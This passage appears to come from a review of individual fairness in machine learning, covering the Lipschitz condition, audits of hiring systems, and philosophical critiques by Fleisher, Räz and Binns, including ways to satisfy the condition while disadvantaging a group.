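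The auditor also needs probabilities, because the most probable answer is always just a yes or no. If a language model's provider does not reveal them, the auditor can estimate them by sampling many answers and counting how many are yes. Estimating the difference between two applicants' probabilities to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, can take about 770 answers for each applicant. At that rate, the 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit would require about 37 million answers per model.

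*Measuring Individual User Fairness* (2026) provides the form of such a test for recommender systems. It treats a system as fair if the quality of two users' recommendations differs by no more than the distance between their profiles. This is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, applied to recommendation quality.

### Use in deployed systems

Companies have begun to develop paired audits for their own use. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe one in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They use language models to write résumés, then add signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A matching system ranks the résumés, and the audit measures changes in score and rank, how often candidates cross the shortlist cut-off, and whether selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule.

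The demonstration used five jobs, 100 base candidates and ten versions of each candidate, not a live hiring system. Changes in score and shortlisting stayed within tolerance for every version, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality produced borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral version, which contained no demographic signal, so such a result is not by itself evidence of discrimination. Some of the signals may also be relevant to a job, as language often is, and résumés that differ in those signals are then not at distance zero.

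This audit sets no limit on how fast scores may change with qualifications, and US law does not require one. Nguyen and colleagues report that no US state or federal statute or regulation has implemented the technical criterion of individual fairness. No documented case was found of an organisation imposing a Lipschitz fairness constraint on a system in use. Some may do so without disclosing it, since companies rarely publish the constraints they use in training.

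## Arguments about whether the condition captures fairness

Even if the metric is right and no pair of people exceeds the bound, people can still dispute whether the predictor is fair. The Lipschitz condition is a precise version of the principle, associated with Aristotle, of treating like cases alike. Some objections apply to any form of that principle, while others apply only to the Lipschitz form, which measures likeness with a number and limits differences in treatment without specifying who should be treated better.

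In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives four arguments that the condition is not a definition of fairness and should not be the only test for it.

### Treating everyone similarly and badly

Fleisher describes a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. No applicant is treated worse than a similar one, but those who would have succeeded at college can still complain of unfairness. In another case, developers build a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and satisfies the condition. They then raise every score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between scores do not change, so the condition still holds. Likewise, if loan approval probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 satisfy the condition, so do 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

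Dwork and colleagues knew that constant predictors satisfy the condition, and left the choice among satisfying predictors to the decision-maker's interests. A lender has reason not to reject everyone, since it would earn nothing, but a court that fears blame for releasing dangerous defendants may prefer risk scores that are too high. Räz (2023) gives a better reply in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, arguing that rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, since discrimination puts members of a socially salient group at a relative disadvantage because of their membership. Dwork and colleagues set out to prevent discrimination, and Fleisher's cases do not show that the condition fails to do so. The cases do show that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, and Fleisher knows of no reply that defends the view that it is enough.

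Fairness may not always require treating similar people similarly. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based version of the principle would forbid a minimum driving age, since people born a day apart would have different rights. The state could satisfy the Lipschitz condition only by granting the right to drive through a lottery, with odds that rise gradually with age, which few people would consider fairer. This objection applies to versions that measure degrees of likeness. A rule requiring identical treatment only for identical cases would permit the age limit, but it would also permit almost any other difference in treatment.

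The Lipschitz condition compares chances, and equal chances do not settle every question of fairness. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) discusses an example from Cynthia Dwork with ten felons and five prison beds. People object if a judge picks five felons at random for prison, but they accept it if the court hears the cases in random order and the judge imprisons the first five, then releases the rest because the prison is full. Every felon has a 50% chance of prison under both procedures, so the condition cannot distinguish them.

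### Bias in those who judge similarity

Fleisher's second argument is that a metric learned from human judgements can inherit a bias that the judges share, because averaging many people's answers reduces only their random errors. Suppose 100 people estimate the distance between a Black and a white applicant who are really 0.3 apart. Each person's random error is typically about 0.1, and a shared bias adds 0.1 to every estimate. The average will be close to 0.4, with a random error of only about 0.01. A predictor can then treat the two applicants more differently than it should and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The studies of human judgements mostly measured disagreement, which cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares.

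Fleisher recommends checking group averages as well. If a model uses the extra 0.1 against most Black applicants, their approval rate will fall, which a comparison between groups can detect. The founders also insist that the metric be public, so critics could check whether it places equally qualified applicants further apart when their races differ, and ask for a correction. This works only if the critics do not share the bias.

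Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophy has the same problem, because it too relies on intuitive judgements about cases. Philosophers often respond by testing those judgements against general principles and revising whichever seems less secure, a method known as reflective equilibrium. The same method could be used with a metric that is open to continual revision. Auditors who report unfair pairs without using a metric can also be biased, so the problem is not specific to the Lipschitz form.

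### Moral judgements that come before the metric

Choosing a metric requires deciding which differences between people should count. Fleisher compares two universities. At the first, a model trained on past admissions favors white applicants. Its predictions of who will succeed are accurate because racism at the university holds Black students back. At the second, a model is trained on decisions that added points to Black applicants' SAT scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to test preparation. Both models use race, and each satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric. The second university's metric might put a white applicant who scored 1400 close to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

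Greater accuracy would not show which metric is fair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggested using the difference between people's true probabilities of the predicted outcome as the metric. If racism reduces a Black student's chance of graduating from 0.9 to 0.7, that metric places the student 0.2 away from an equally able applicant whose chance is still 0.9, and permits a gap of 0.2 in their chances of admission. Fleisher concludes that the condition would be circular as a definition of fairness, because the metric already depends on a judgement about what is fair.

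Philosophers of law have long called the principle of treating like cases alike empty, because the parties to a dispute usually disagree about whether two cases are alike. Technical expertise does not resolve that disagreement. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a metric for health insurance could start from a cardiology project that identifies similar patients. Fleisher doubts that such a project would include the necessary moral judgements. Two patients with the same heart disease may be similar for diagnosis, but that does not settle whether an inherited disease should raise someone's premium.

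The best reply is that Dwork and colleagues never expected the condition to supply these judgements. They wanted a regulator or civil rights organisation to make them publicly, and described their method as agnostic about whether the metric is correct. Fleisher accepts that a metric can be a useful way to collect judgements people have already made. If a university announces that one applicant's score of 1250 is equivalent to another's 1400, but admits them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, anyone can see the inconsistency.

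This reply makes the condition useful, but it does not determine which metric to adopt when a regulator and a civil rights organisation disagree. Cerbone draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rules are fair if people agree to them knowing that the same rules will apply to everyone. Applicants who accept a metric in advance therefore have some reason to accept the results, but lenders and universities rarely ask applicants whether they accept the metric.

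### Whether all differences fit on one scale

Fleisher's last argument is about values that people cannot trade off at any fixed rate. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has done charity work and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which makes her a slightly better applicant than before, but the committee still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly equal at first, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie.

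Fleisher argues that no metric fits this case. Since the committee has no preference between Bridget and Claire, whether Claire scores 1300 or 1320, Bridget must be at almost zero distance from both versions of Claire. But Claire is clearly better with 1320 points than with 1300, so the distance between those two versions must be larger. This breaks the triangle inequality, because the distance between the two versions of Claire is greater than the sum of their distances from Bridget.

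The condition does not strictly need the triangle inequality. In a poster on the same work, Fleisher avoids it by comparing everyone with an ideal applicant, Alice. Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire is, whichever of two scores Claire has, but Claire is closer to Alice with the higher score. No set of distances can satisfy all of these requirements.

Both versions of the argument assume that the committee's lack of preference indicates distances that are equal or close to zero. But a task metric measures how alike two people are, and a committee may have no preference between two very different people. Dwork and colleagues made a similar distinction, remarking that a credit score looks like a measure of quality but that a metric with several attributes is much less clearly one. Suppose Bridget is 0.05 from both versions of Claire, which are 0.02 apart. These distances obey the triangle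 inequality, and the committee could admit Bridget with probability 0.50 and Claire with probability 0.49 or 0.51, depending on her score, without violating the condition.

The argument still shows that part of a metric can be arbitrary. If there is no correct way to weigh charity work against science prizes, a regulator could defend a distance of 0.5 between Bridget and Claire as easily as 0.05, and the condition would then allow a gap between their predictions ten times as large. The objection applies only to numerical forms of the principle. Fleisher suggests replacing the numbers with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, but this would constrain predictors less.

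### Harming a chosen group within the bound

Räz asks whether a decision-maker can satisfy the condition and still harm people it has singled out, and calls this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The decision-maker starts with scores that satisfy the condition and changes them without moving any two further apart, so the new scores also satisfy it.

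A local contraction gives everyone whose score falls in a chosen interval the score at its lower end, and lowers every score above the interval by the interval's width. A folding map reverses the order within the interval and lowers every score above it by twice the width. The table shows both maps for the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, with approval probabilities as scores.

| Original score | Share of group S | Share of group T | After contraction | After folding |
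|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Groups S and T both start with an average approval probability of 0.52. The contraction lowers it to 0.44 for S and 0.48 for T, so S loses twice as much. Folding lowers it to 0.36 for S and 0.44 for T, which doubles the gap between the groups from 0.04 to 0.08. Räz proves that S loses at least as much as T if S's scores are at least as dense as T's throughout the interval and the same share of each group scores above it.

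Folding also lets a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one. Someone who scored 0.52 ends up at 0.48, while someone who scored 0.58 falls to 0.42. Dwork and colleagues claimed that their condition prevents a firm from choosing weak minority candidates to justify later discrimination. Räz shows that a milder version of this practice can still satisfy the condition, although the condition keeps the weaker candidate's lead from exceeding the distance between the two candidates.

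These manipulations work only if the groups have different score distributions, and a manipulator has to accept that they also hurt members of T. If the metric is the difference in original scores, the earthmover distance between S and T is 0.16, and no manipulation that satisfies the condition can produce a larger gap. A check for statistical parity would detect both gaps in the example. Folding would also make the scores less accurate. Räz is more concerned about contractions because they preserve the order of scores and can arise innocently, for example when a developer normalises scores.

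Räz's manipulations are possible because the Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two outputs may be but lets them move closer together or swap places. Ben-David and colleagues propose giving individual fairness a direction, for example by ordering the possible decisions. A rule that preserves the order of candidates would prevent folding, but not contraction.

### Metrics that permit everything

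Räz also examines what happens when someone manipulates the metric instead of the scores. Suppose the recorded features identify every person uniquely, as a DNA sequence or fingerprint would, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. If differences in treatment cannot exceed 1, every predictor satisfies the condition.

The same problem can arise when the metric depends on true outcomes. Räz considers a rule that requires equal predictions only for people whose true outcome probabilities are identical. With detailed features, such people are rare. Two applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.7312 and 0.7313 would count as completely different, so a lender could always approve one and always refuse the other. Using the difference between the probabilities as the metric would prevent this, because the applicants would be only 0.0001 apart. Räz points out that metrics with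 intermediate distances can also be weak if they heavily weight features that single people out.

This result is a mathematical version of Fleisher's charge of emptiness. The problem is serious if the lender writes the metric, but smaller under the founders' proposal, because a public body could reject a metric that treats all people as maximally different. Räz accepts that making these choices explicit is valuable, but questions why they must be expressed as a metric.

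Räz would keep that explicitness and combine individual criteria with group criteria, because each can prevent some manipulations of the other. He would also require predictors to preserve other structure, such as the order of candidates, where it matters, and allow conditions weaker than a metric when outcomes do not fit on one scale. Whoever sets the criterion should also examine which features represent people and what form the predictions take.

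### What group and individual criteria assume about the world

Part of the dispute over group fairness concerns how well recorded data (the observed space) reflect people's real qualities (the construct space). Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews. One, "what you see is what you get", is the belief that measurement hardly changes the distances between people. The other, "we're all equal", is the belief that large differences between groups' measurements come from bias.

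Under the first worldview, applying an individual fairness criterion to the measurements ensures that people with similar real qualities receive similar outcomes. If measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most 0.02, and the predictor changes it by at most another 0.03, then two people who are really 0.1 apart receive outcomes at most 0.15 apart. Under the second worldview, giving groups similar outcomes ensures that the whole process, from real qualities to decisions, does not separate the groups much.

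As the earlier example of a biased test showed, a fairness criterion that assumes the wrong worldview either carries the bias into decisions or disadvantages the more able group. We cannot tell from data which worldview is right, because nobody observes people's real qualities directly.

The worldviews can also express moral choices. Suppose two groups have equal potential at birth, but one attends worse schools and has weaker academic skills at 18. Two colleges can agree that a test measures those skills accurately but use it differently because they disagree about the purpose of admissions. A college that wants to reward current skill can rely on the scores, while one that wants to counteract unequal schooling can treat the groups as equal.

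Friedler and colleagues classify the founding paper under "what you see is what you get", because they consider its metric unknowable unless the measurements are reliable or their distortion is known. For example, a regulator who knows that a test marks everyone in one group down by 0.2 can add 0.2 to their scores before computing distances. Friedler and colleagues therefore show that choosing a criterion requires an assumption about the data, but not that individual fairness has to take the measurements at face value.

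### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of criteria do not rest on conflicting principles. Treating like cases alike is consistent with egalitarianism, which requires equality in some important respect. Some egalitarians believe that people should not be worse off because of bad luck. They can build this belief into the similarity metric, for example by treating an applicant who took an exam in a second language as more qualified than a native speaker with the same score.

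In Binns's main example, an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points. It can then require statistical parity or use a metric that treats 1500 points in group A as equivalent to 1600 in group B. If the panel instead concludes that the difference in scores comes from personal choices, it can compare the raw scores or require equal calibration.

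| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns argues that the real conflict is over whether to correct for bias in the data. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse repayment record may appeal to individual fairness. But if the records are misleading because bank clerks were more lenient when men paid late, a similarity metric that corrects for this could also favour the woman. The man's complaint is then about whether the correction is justified.

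The conflict that Xu and Strohmer found supports this view. Parity moved two applicants with the same original score to 0.6 and 0.4, which violates the condition if the metric compares original scores. But the applicants ranked at 62.5% and 37.5% within their own groups. If the metric compares these ranks instead, the applicants are 0.25 apart, and the condition allows the 0.2 gap between their new scores.

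Criteria in the same row can still conflict, as calibration and the Lipschitz condition do when the groups' base rates are too far apart. An average correction can also be unfair to individuals. If adversity lowers group A's scores by 100 points on average, some members may have lost 200 points and others none, but the adjusted metric adds 100 points for everyone in the group. A panel that attributes only half of the difference between groups to unjust structures could add 50 points, and would consider full parity an overcorrection. Binns shows that the principles are compatible, but decision-makers may still face trade-offs when they apply them.

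Researchers still debate what equality should mean. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that demographic parity can make a model look fair even when it treats groups differently, and proposes measuring equal treatment instead. It leaves the choice between political philosophies to social scientists and the public.

### Objections to any rule of similarity

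Some people believe that fairness requires judging each person as a unique individual. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that individual fairness does not provide it. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises about a group, however small. A human reviewer could consider a circumstance missing from those features, such as a family emergency that caused a late payment.

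Räz argues that the Lipschitz condition is compatible with treating people as individuals, because a metric that separates every pair of people lets a predictor treat each of them individually. But under such a metric, the condition permits any treatment, so it doesn't require individual attention. The predictor also still uses only the features that its developers chose to record.

Other objections concern the decision-maker. Cerbone discusses relational egalitarians such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who regard justice as a virtue of agents instead of a pattern in how they distribute benefits. On this view, no rule about similar outcomes, including a Lipschitz bound, can fully capture fairness. Binns notes that people can question whether a decision-maker should have the power to make such decisions with a model, even if its assumptions about discrimination are correct.

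In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher proposes treating criteria of this kind as evidence of fairness or unfairness, whose weight depends on the system and on what people know about its context. The paper concentrates on group criteria but extends the proposal to individual fairness, and Fleisher does not conclude that developers should abandon the condition. Passing a test is good evidence only if an unfair model would probably have failed it. A regulator therefore learns little when a constant predictor passes, or when a lender passes using a metric it wrote itself.
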